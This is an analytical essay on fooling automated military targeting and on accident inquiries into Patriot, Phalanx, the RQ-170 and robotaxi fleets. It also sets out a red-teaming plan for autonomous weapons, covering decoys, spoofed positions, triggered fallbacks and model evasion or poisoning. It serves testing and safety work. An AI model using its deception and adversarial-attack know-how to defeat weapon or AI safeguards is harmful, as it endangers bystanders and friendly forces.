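The Iran conflict has made wasted shots more serious for Ukraine. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reports that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from an average of 37% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in April, probably because that conflict had used up so many Patriot interceptors. This is evidence of a shortage, not of deception, but the shortage means a decoy that draws an interceptor can do more damage than its price suggests.

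### Deceiving the whole chain

Maurin argues that because automated systems increasingly connect sensors, classifiers and decisions, armies should try to deceive the entire chain and exploit the speed of its decisions, rather than treat each decoy as a separate trick. Units at every level, from a section of a few soldiers to a corps, should tell one consistent false story. A fake vehicle would then come with the radio traffic and movements of a real one.

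The main evidence comes from a command post in Pokrovsk, where Maurin tricked Russian soldiers into revealing themselves in January 2025. The Ukrainians didn't know whether the Russians had taken a trench that Ukrainian soldiers were supposed to occupy the next day. They knew the Russians were listening to their radio, so Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed three figures, two of them armed, leave a bunker and start checking the trench. The Ukrainians now knew that the Russians had taken it.

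The episode is good evidence that a false signal can provoke a revealing response. But that response came from soldiers, and Maurin only proposes that false signals would also affect automated classifiers. He also notes that not every targeting chain is automated. He has a commercial interest in the argument through his decoy company, Fog Defence.

Maurin expects a decoy to help even if the enemy eventually rejects it, because checking it takes up an analyst's attention or a classifier's capacity. The point about attention is more convincing, because a classifier can process images far faster than a person and overloading it would take many more decoys. Suppose an analyst needs 30 seconds to check each object that the software flags, or 120 objects an hour. If the software flags 100 real targets and 100 decoys in an hour, the analyst will not get to 80 of them and will miss about 40 real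 targets, even after correctly identifying every decoy checked.

Maurin's method may therefore work best against a force that requires a person to confirm attacks. The force could remove the delay by letting the software attack without confirmation, but its weapons would then fire at every decoy the software mistook for a target. An opponent could gain from either choice, so the force would need to know how often the software is wrong before deciding which is worse.

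The argument for consistency is also plausible but untested. A system that combines several sensors can reject a dummy tank that gives off no heat, so there is reason to deceive all the sensors together. But each added signal is another that the deceiver can get wrong. The Russian inflatables and the Gerbera show that armies will pay for convincing signatures, but this isn't evidence that coordinated decoys work better than the same number of uncoordinated ones.

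### What is missing

The most useful missing figures are hit rates with and without each countermeasure, which a few videos of burning striped trucks can't provide. If drones hit plain trucks in 30% of attacks and striped paint cut that to 20%, researchers would need about 290 attacks on each kind of truck for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

The paint is mainly meant to prevent attacks, so even a large collection of attacks would leave out its successes. Ukraine doesn't know how many striped trucks its drones failed to notice, and although Russia knows how many trucks it painted and how many of those it lost, it doesn't know how many drones flew over the rest. A Ukrainian developer could test the paint's effect by flying drones with the same software over painted and plain trucks on a test range. Brave1 may well have done so, but its spokesman declined to discuss specifics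 with RFE/RL.

There is also no public proof that any of the Russian dummies or paint fooled a machine rather than a person. A video of a drone diving on a mannequin wouldn't settle this, because a pilot may have been steering. If the drone had no radio antenna, as investigators noted after the Zaporizhzhia strike, a pilot would be much less likely, but someone could still have chosen the location before launch. The best evidence would be the onboard computer's record of the label and confidence score it gave the mannequin. With a drone like the Hornet, investigators would also need to know what the operator saw, since the operator may accept a dummy as a target because the software flagged it.

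## Panic-like failures: what accident inquiries show

Accident investigators often have the evidence that is missing from Ukraine, such as flight recorders, wreckage and statements from the people who fired. Investigators and reporters describe three ways an automated system can harm its own side. A defensive weapon can mistake a friendly ship or aircraft for a threat, a fallback behaviour can start at the wrong time or place, and many machines can fail together because they all depend on the same thing. In most of these cases, no enemy was trying to cause the failure.

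### A gun that fired at chaff

Before dawn on 25 February 1991, an Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at American and British warships off Kuwait. One soon fell into the sea. The other flew towards the battleship USS Missouri at 605 knots until the British destroyer Gloucester shot it down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*. At that speed, the missile covered a nautical mile every six seconds, leaving almost no time to aim a short-range gun by hand. The frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles from Missouri, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode.

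During the attack, Missouri launched chaff to confuse the missile, and Jarrett's gun fired a short burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship, according to the US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*. Most had lost their energy and bounced off, but one pierced thin metal and passed through a guest berth. There were no casualties.

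The enemy missile prompted the launch of chaff, the gun reacted to the chaff, and the battleship was in the line of fire. It is unclear why the gun reacted, and the Department of Defense writes only that it malfunctioned "for some reason". The department was investigating exposure to depleted uranium, so it was more interested in what the rounds were made of than in why the gun fired. If the gun's software took the chaff for an incoming missile, the gun may have been following its rules correctly. The Naval History and Heritage Command leaves out the burst and says that Jarrett and a helicopter launched chaff, without mentioning any from Missouri, though all three may have launched it.

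### The Tornado over Kuwait

The 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado is much better documented. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed the aircraft as it returned from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry and explains why Patriot classified the aircraft as a missile. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including failure to answer an electronic "friend or foe" signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars, were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began descending towards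 its base without answering the signal.

The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw the missile symbol coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

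Several safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the signal, had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that software chose the targets. The procedures for returning aircraft also took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

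These safeguards were probably less independent than they looked. Poor communications may have kept the battery from receiving the codes. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft could not have answered in the simpler mode anyway.

The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. This would have reduced false positives, at the risk of missing a missile nobody expected Iraq to have. But the board could not change an American weapon. Its published recommendations include research into transponder failures, closer coordination over airspace and sending the full report to the American investigators. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry also wanted every aircraft to test its transponder with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure.

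US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but five of the eight contributory factors it listed concerned Patriot or how the Army used it.

### A precaution that backfired

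After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units put their launchers on standby, apparently so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) argues that this arrangement led to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had led a study of both accidents.

In his account, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the computers were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker to look for the ballistic missile but instead found the F/A-18 flown by Lt. Nathan White, who died.

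Central Command gave a different explanation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) also says that the system misclassified the aircraft.

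According to Central Command, people misjudged a real object and decided to shoot at it. Hawley's later account is that the software fired at an object that wasn't there, after an order that nobody meant as permission to fire. Hawley's team read documents from the official inquiries, but some of these are classified, so outsiders cannot easily determine which account is right. The two accounts could be partly compatible. If the same interference affected both batteries, their agreement was little better as evidence than a single report.

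If Hawley's later account is right, the precaution had turned the ordinary order to ready a launcher into the last step before firing, and the tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of those engagements clearly succeeded and the other probably did. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

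Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. Hawley points out that these two made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units. The share was this high despite the low error rate per flight because there were so few real targets. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate precisely the long-run share of engagements that would hit friendly aircraft, which could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

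The board also counted a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. It recommended fixing the encrypted identification system, which had performed poorly in many exercises, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and having air-defence systems share more of what they detected. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, so the board called for new software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

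Hawley doubts that a person at the controls is enough. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over within a minute. With a poorly trained crew, Hawley writes, an automated system becomes "a de facto fully automated system". He had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some interest in presenting the accidents as predictable. But Army tests had also found Patriot's classification errors before the war, and the Army did not tell operators about them in training. By 2017 the Army had added checks before firing and was teaching crews to question the computer. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

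A more recent accident shows that people can also make serious errors without automatic fire. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea. One destroyed an aircraft, whose crew ejected, and the other passed within one or two plane lengths of the second. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Janes reports that the Navy also blamed a lack of joint training and of forceful backup from the crew. More human control may therefore prevent some errors like those of 2003, but it doesn't prevent all friendly fire.

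### The drone that came down in Iran

On 29 November 2011, American operators lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone flying for the CIA. Iran showed it nearly intact on television on 8 December. The drone was designed to return to base automatically if it lost contact. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether Iran exploited this behaviour.

Iran's version comes from an unnamed engineer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said Iranian specialists jammed the control link, which put the drone on autopilot, and then used false satellite positions to make it land in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. He said its underside was damaged because the altitudes of the two places differ by a few metres.

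After a ten-week review, CIA investigators suspected that one of a downed US drone's three main data streams had sent its operator bad information, according to Fox News' *US data in Iranian hands after downed drone*. The operator may then have landed the drone by mistake. An American official told the Associated Press that "the Iranians had nothing to do with it", and a congressional official also ruled out jamming. However, the investigators did not have the drone and could not reproduce the fault.

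Outside experts doubted the Iranian account but didn't rule it out. According to UAS Vision's *Experts Sceptical About Iran’s GPS Hack Claim on RQ-170*, the trick would have required the drone to fall back on open civil signals when it lost the encrypted military ones. Humphreys added that antennas on top of a drone can sometimes reject false signals from below. WIRED's *Iran’s Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) said the claim was not implausible, but that the feat was much harder than Iran suggested.

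The American denials are not conclusive either. As Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reported, officials said there was no evidence of hacking, but it was not clear how they would know. A drone that accepts a false position will report it to its operator as true. The bad data in the CIA review could therefore have come from an attack or a fault.

An analyst in The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* inferred a software or mechanical failure because the drone had not returned to base. But the drone would also have failed to return if the engineer was telling the truth, because the fallback would have started and sent it "home" to the wrong place. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) still describes the method as never confirmed.

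Fox News reports that the drone was also programmed to dump its data after a malfunction, but that the faulty data stream could have prevented this. A single fault may therefore make a fallback necessary and also disable it.

The 2025 survey also lists a case in which interference reportedly did make a drone harm its own side. During a 2012 test at Incheon, South Korea, satellite navigation jamming caused a helicopter drone to crash into its control van, killing an engineer and injuring two remote pilots. The survey attributes the jamming to an unknown attacker. Jamming can cover a wide area, so the attacker may not have been targeting that drone.

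### Robotaxis that stopped together

The clearest recent examples of fleets failing together are civilian. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and the delayed cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which raised the further risk of cars losing contact with the staff altogether.

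A single car waiting at a junction as a precaution would have caused little trouble, but all the cars sent their requests for help to the same queue. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a blackout raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Installing different software in half of the cars would shorten the queue only if that software sent fewer requests.

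The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that staff may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, it later began updating all its cars to give them more information about regional power cuts.

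A larger failure followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. The police said nobody was hurt.

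This was almost certainly a common-mode failure, because a hundred cars would not break down on the same evening by coincidence. The police suspected a "system failure", but that does not identify the shared fault, and the cause was still under investigation when Reuters (2026) reported on it the next day. China later responded to this one company's failure by suspending new robotaxi licences and stopping companies across the industry from adding driverless cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

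Stopping is usually a sensible fallback for a car, but not on an elevated road or in front of an ambulance. After the San Francisco blackout, Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

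### What the enemy contributed

The published accounts mention no attacker in either robotaxi failure. In the military accidents an enemy was nearby, but there is little sign that it intended the result. Jarrett's gun fired at chaff launched in response to an Iraqi missile, but Iraq was trying to hit the battleship, not to make one American ship shoot at another. The threat of Iraqi missiles in 2003 explains why Patriot crews were ready to fire so quickly, but no inquiry found that Iraq had caused either misidentification. Gettysburg's crew had been dealing with a volley of Houthi drones and missiles, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. This added to the stress on the ship, but the Houthis did not make the American jets look like missiles.

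Only the RQ-170 and the Incheon crash may have involved deliberate interference with the machine itself, and this is not firmly established in either case. The accidents therefore show that such failures can happen, but not that an opponent can cause them at will. To reproduce the Tornado's loss, an enemy would have needed a hidden transponder fault, a battery with missing codes and poor communications, and an aircraft descending towards it, all at once. The swarm simulations in which one misled drone made others crash are better evidence that an opponent could cause a failure on purpose, but the researchers could keep trying attacks until one worked.

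An enemy can make accidents more likely without controlling them. Frequent missile attacks give commanders a reason to leave weapons in automatic mode and crews a reason to fire early, so even an attack that misses can lead the defenders to shoot at their own side.

### The price of a cautious fallback

After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get approval. In his view the decision took Patriot out of the war, so two mistakes had disabled the system more thoroughly than Iraq had. Luckily for the troops it was defending, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

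An opponent can gain in a similar way from an autonomous weapon that breaks off whenever it loses its link. Suppose an owner flies 100 missions and 10 of the weapons lose their links by chance. If those 10 carried on, they would hit seven real targets and one group of bystanders, and two would miss. Because all 10 break off, the owner loses seven hits but spares one group of bystanders. If an opponent learns to make the weapons break off in 60 missions, the owner loses 42 hits and spares six groups.

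The opponent has made the owner lose six times as many hits to the fallback, but the fallback also prevents six times as much harm. The owner still loses seven hits for each group spared, so an owner who accepted that trade before has no new reason to remove the fallback. But the owner will be more tempted to remove it, because the lost hits are now too numerous to ignore. The calculation also assumes that weapons without links are equally dangerous everywhere. If the opponent mostly triggers the fallback over trenches with no civilians nearby, the owner loses just as many hits for much less protection.

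The weapon's behaviour after breaking off also matters. Landing may protect people below but can give the enemy an intact machine to study, as happened with the RQ-170. Returning home avoids that but brings an armed weapon back towards its own side, and it may have the wrong location for home. Flying on to an empty area and disarming is safer if the weapon still has its correct position, but spoofing can falsify that position.

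Caution is usually the better choice for a weapon that attacks, because the owner can often repeat a lost mission but cannot undo a strike on bystanders. The choice is harder for a weapon that defends people. Patriot may kill a friendly pilot if it wrongly fires, but a missile may kill the troops Patriot is protecting if it wrongly holds its fire. The commander has to judge which mistake is more likely that day, and an opponent will try to mislead the commander.

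## What red-teaming should cover

Red-teaming can help a commander judge those risks much better. Testers on the commander's own side try to make the weapon fail as an opponent would, including by misleading it.

### What the official rules require

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adaptive adversaries who use "realistic and practicable countermeasures". An earlier version required testing to "ensure" this, and Scharre calls the new wording softer in a commentary published by the think tank CNAS (2023). The change may not matter much, because no finite set of tests could ensure this. The words "realistic and practicable" could matter more, since a test planner could use them to rule out strange tricks such as somersaulting towards a sensor, which many planners would probably have called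 unrealistic before the Marines did it.

The directive's main aim is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to attack, including friendly troops and bystanders. Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must check that its tests included possible enemy actions.

The directive requires most autonomous weapons to be approved by three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, or the countermeasures it is likely to face, have changed substantially. But weapons that defend ships and bases against fast or massed attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt. Phalanx would normally qualify, and Patriot probably would too. Exempt weapons must still be tested, but the accidents of 1991 and 2003 involved weapons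 of this kind. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior officials' review when the military need is urgent.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, gives more detailed instructions. Testers must withhold one set of test data from the developers, so that nobody can tune the model to it, and must include examples unlike the training data. They must also try to evade the model, poison its data and extract information from it. Once a system is in use, they support monitoring that can disengage it, or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode, if it misbehaves.

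The manual concentrates on models trained on labelled examples, for which test procedures are more mature. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. This leaves out two of the best-documented weaknesses. KataGo and the simulated robots that fell over learned through reinforcement learning, and the systems that obeyed written signs used generative models. Directive 3000.09 still applies to weapons built on these methods, but their testers lack a detailed procedure.

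In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without any public announcement of a new text. The memorandum also calls for a yearly review of the directive, standard test methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It defines robustness as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including those outside a system's intended operating conditions. This is a demanding standard if testers take it seriously, because an opponent will try to create conditions the system was not intended for.

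Fewer people may be available to apply the standard. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office that wrote the manual to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size.

British forces work under Joint Service Publication 936, the defence ministry's rules on AI. The November 2024 version requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither phrase gives testers a minimum number of seconds a supervisor must have to act, or a minimum share of wrong attacks the supervisor must be able to stop.

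### GARD, SABER and Counter Autonomy

In 2019 DARPA began Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to find defences that work against broad classes of attack, because a defence designed for one known attack often fails against others. In 2021 its researchers released free tools, including a test bed for comparing attacks and defences under the same conditions and a collection of photographs containing printed adversarial patterns. These tools mainly test models, rather than a weapon's sensors, flight controller and fallback behaviour.

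DARPA's newer SABER programme concentrates on complete systems. Its official description, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, says that researchers have usually tested attacks in far more controlled surroundings than a battlefield, and concludes that the operational risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". *FlyTrap*'s flights against commercial drones fill a little of this gap. SABER aims to build a model red team that can assess autonomous air and ground systems likely to enter service within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*.

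Two features of SABER's design address weaknesses in earlier experiments. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the red team will receive different amounts of information about a system, to show how much inside knowledge matters. The team will also have to consider several sensors. The ground vehicle carries colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone carries colour and thermal cameras, so a trick that affects only one sensor may not be enough. DARPA plans to form one team of specialists from several contractors, including hacking experts. Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian told DARPA that researchers have not fully explored how an adversary could combine different kinds of attack.

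The Pentagon has also studied how to defend against autonomous systems. In June 2018 its research chief asked the Defense Science Board to examine the threat they pose to US forces and the gaps in US defences, according to Inside Defense. The resulting study, *Counter Autonomy*, found in 2020 that the United States was laying the groundwork for its own autonomous weapons but not preparing enough for those of its adversaries, Inside Defense reports. The board lists the executive summary as a public document and asks readers to contact it about the full report.

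If an American red team finds a flaw in a common type of model, enemy weapons built on a similar model may have the same flaw.

### A coverage list

The evidence from animals, homing weapons, experiments, current wars and accidents suggests eight things that a red team should test.

| What to test | Failure to look for | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| False signals | The weapon accepts a false position and carries on | Largest position error before it notices |
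| False targets | It attacks decoys or civilian objects | Share of shots that hit real targets when the team uses its best decoy |
| Changed appearance | It misses altered targets or, after retraining, attacks harmless lookalikes | Lowest detection rate for any alteration, and false positives among civilian vehicles |
| Strange behaviour by opponents | It beats normal opponents but fails against an odd one | Success rate against an opponent trained to beat it |
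| Triggered fallbacks | An opponent can make it stop, land or go home | Share of missions lost |
| Fleet-wide failure | One cause disables or misdirects many units | Largest share of the fleet affected, and time to recover |
| Captured hardware | An intact weapon reveals a rule that an opponent can use | Time from capture to first exploit |
| Misdirected weapons | A diverted weapon hits friendly troops or civilians | Share of all attacks that end this way |

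In most of these tests, the worst result matters more than the average. Suppose testers try ten paint schemes on trucks. The weapon detects 95% of the trucks painted in nine of the schemes, but only 20% of those painted in the tenth. The average is 87.5%, but an opponent who finds the tenth scheme will put it on every truck, so the useful figure is 20%. There may be a worse scheme that the team didn't find, so its report should also record how many people looked, for how long and with what information.

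CNAS (2025) warns that a component's technical scores may not reflect how well the system performs in operation. Testers should therefore record what the weapon hit as well as the scores.

Many tests record only whether the weapon hit its target, not where it went if it was diverted. Suppose version A of a weapon is diverted in 10% of attacks and hits a bystander in half of those, while version B is diverted in 20% and hits a bystander in 5% of those. Version A hits bystanders in 5% of all attacks and version B in 1%, but a test that counted only misses would favour version A. The missiles that hit the merchant ship Atlantic Conveyor had already been diverted from the warships, so a test range needs stand-ins for merchant ships, houses and friendly vehicles as well as targets.

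The red team should test fallbacks while the sensors are already receiving false information, because one fault can both trigger a fallback and disable it, as may have happened to the RQ-170. It should also test the manual's safeguard of returning to an earlier version of the software, because that version may contain a weakness that the owner has since fixed.

Red-teaming should test how much an adversary gains from capturing a weapon by comparing a team that has an intact one with a team that has only watched it fly. If the team with the weapon finds an exploit in two days and the other takes 60, secrecy is valuable and the owner should plan to change the software soon after any loss. If they take 10 and 12 days, as RAND's experiment on small photographs would suggest, secrecy adds little protection. Testers should repeat the comparison with several teams, because one team may be better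 or luckier.

Fleet-wide failure is hard to test with real weapons because nobody wants to fly a thousand armed drones at once. The manual encourages testers to connect real equipment to simulations, so a few real drones could fly alongside hundreds of simulated ones running the same software. Such a test would have a good chance of revealing problems like the queue of requests that delayed Waymo's cars. It would be less likely to reveal a fault in the network or the weather sensor if the simulation left those out.

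### Measuring time

The average time to a first exploit is misleading if it leaves out the teams that found none. Suppose five teams each get 100 hours. Three find an exploit, after 6, 20 and 45 hours, and two find nothing. The three successful teams averaged about 24 hours, but the median for all five is 45 hours, because the other two would have needed more than 100.

That figure is most useful alongside the time to repair. If an opponent needs E days on average to find a new trick after each repair, and the owner needs R days to notice and repair it, the share of time during which the opponent has a working trick is

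R / (E + R)

If the opponent takes 20 days to find a trick that works (E) and the owner takes 10 days to repair the weapon (R), the weapon is exploitable a third of the time. Halving the repair time to five days or doubling the search time to 40 cuts this to a fifth, so the owner should usually choose whichever is cheaper. If most of the ten days pass before anyone notices the trick, better video of each strike may help more than a better model.

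The formula assumes that the opponent starts looking for a new trick only after losing the old one. A patient opponent would keep several in reserve and might then be able to exploit the weapon nearly all the time.

### Who should test

Developers know the most about a weapon's model, but they have an interest in its success and tend to test the situations they expected. Government testers are more independent but may not have the access they need. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods from AI research are inadequate for Pentagon programmes because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. A tester who has only the finished product cannot use a method that requires the model's internal numbers.

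The Department of Defense tells testers to negotiate access when officials write the contract. Testers should get the training data, the trained model and the details of how the developers trained it, but the developers should never see the independent test data. This arrangement is sensible, but it gives testers more information than most enemies would have, so some testers should work without that information.

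Red teams should also include ordinary soldiers, because the Marines needed no technical knowledge to beat a detector, and people who are very good at the relevant task. A strong Go player turned a program's odd strategy against KataGo into one that people could use, and experienced drone pilots or air-defence crews might do the same with strategies against a weapon.

Whoever tests the weapon should not report to a manager whose schedule depends on the weapon passing. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June memorandum places accountability for military AI within the chain of command, not with outside regulators. That makes an independent testing office inside the military more important, and its loss of staff more worrying.

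### How free testers should be

A scripted test lets the owner compare one version of a weapon with the next, because both face the same situations. An unscripted test is better at finding surprises. Hawley reported that Patriot's errors still appeared in tests when events departed from the script, so a programme of only scripted tests would probably miss some of the most dangerous failures.

The two methods work best together. Testers can improvise for part of each trial, then add any tricks that work to the scripted tests for every later version. The manual already expects the independent test data to grow over time. Before ruling out a trick as unrealistic, officials should have to explain in writing why an enemy could not do it. They can reasonably exclude a trick because of cost, but not because it seems strange.

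Safety rules limit how freely people can improvise around a moving weapon. CNAS recommends broadening these rules to reflect the different risks that crewed and uncrewed systems pose to human life. If a cheap drone without a warhead crashes on an empty range, the owner loses only the drone, so testers can try things that would be reckless with a pilot aboard. The case for this freedom is weaker when soldiers act as targets, because even an unarmed drone can kill someone at full speed.

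### Retesting after each retraining

Retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. According to the manual, training the same design on the same data several times can produce different models. An update that teaches a drone to recognise striped trucks might therefore change how it reacts to ambulances. Converting or compressing a model to fit on a small onboard computer can change its behaviour too, so the final tests should use the version that will run on the drone.

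Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing of every software change after the first operational tests, to make sure that safety features still work. It doesn't define what counts as appropriate, or how far an algorithm must change before the weapon needs new senior approval. An owner who retrains a model every week could reasonably argue that no single update is substantial, even though 50 small ones might add up to a very different weapon. Comparing each update with the last version that officials approved, rather than with the previous week's version, would prevent this.

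Full retesting every week is impractical and could leave troops with a weapon whose weakness the enemy already knows. Suppose an opponent needs 30 days to find each new weakness, and the owner needs three days to notice it and retrain. If retesting takes 12 days, the weapon is exploitable a third of the time. If retesting takes two days, the share falls to about 14%, but the shorter test is more likely to miss a bad update.

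One compromise is to run every past exploit against the new version automatically, check it against a fixed set of civilian objects, and give a small team a day to attack it freely. The owner could then install the update on a tenth of the fleet first, so that a bad update would affect fewer weapons and the owner could compare the two versions in use. This works poorly if the old version's flaw is endangering people. It may then be better to ground the weapons until the full tests are complete.

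### Sharing findings

Findings must reach everyone who uses the affected part, which may include other services, allies and makers of different weapons. If one company's recognition model is used in four types of drone, telling only the owner of one type leaves the other three exposed. But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

The Pentagon has mostly chosen secrecy. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed under Directive 3000.09. They have good reasons to hide a weapon's flaws, but it is less clear how an opponent would benefit from knowing that a review took place.

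A report can separate the information needed to judge a risk from the information needed to exploit it. The public version could state the class of failure, the worst result, the time to repair and whether the repair worked. The trigger, settings and recordings would stay with those making the repair. Legislative text summarised by AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, follows a similar principle. It requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about waivers under Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, and allows a classified annex.

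Even a careful summary reveals something an opponent can use. An opponent who learns that a weapon failed against changed appearance, but not against false signals, knows which weakness to investigate. For a weapon already in use, the owner should usually wait until every user has installed the repair before publishing even a summary.

Red teams also face a conflict of interest that researchers who study civilian drones can mostly avoid. If a flaw in an American model probably also exists in enemy weapons, the military may want to keep it secret and exploit it. Telling allies and manufacturers would help them fix the flaw, but could also lead the enemy to fix it. Intelligence agencies face the same choice when they find flaws in common software. The case for fixing the flaw is stronger when many friendly weapons have it, because an opponent searching the same published models may already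 have found it.

### Lawful tricks and forbidden ones

Deceiving a weapon is usually legal. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, allows ruses of war and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Inflatable tanks, painted trucks and towed noisemakers are clearly ruses of this kind.

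The treaty forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy through perfidy. This means leading the enemy to believe that the law of war protects someone, or requires the enemy to give protection, while intending to betray that belief. The standard example is pretending to surrender in order to shoot the soldiers who come to accept. Separate rules forbid misusing the red cross, even when nobody dies as a result. An army may therefore paint an ammunition truck so that a drone fails to recognise it, but may not paint a red cross on it to stop the drone attacking it.

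Autonomous weapons make perfidy harder to define, because the treaty's definition refers to an adversary's confidence and software has none. Fooling a machine still seems to be perfidy in some cases. People programmed the weapon to spare those who surrender because the law requires it, so an enemy who abuses that rule is exploiting their good faith. The practical effect would also be the same as when human soldiers are deceived, since owners would be tempted to remove the rule. A red team should test whether false surrenders or false emblems affect a weapon, but the owner should not respond by making it ignore real ones.

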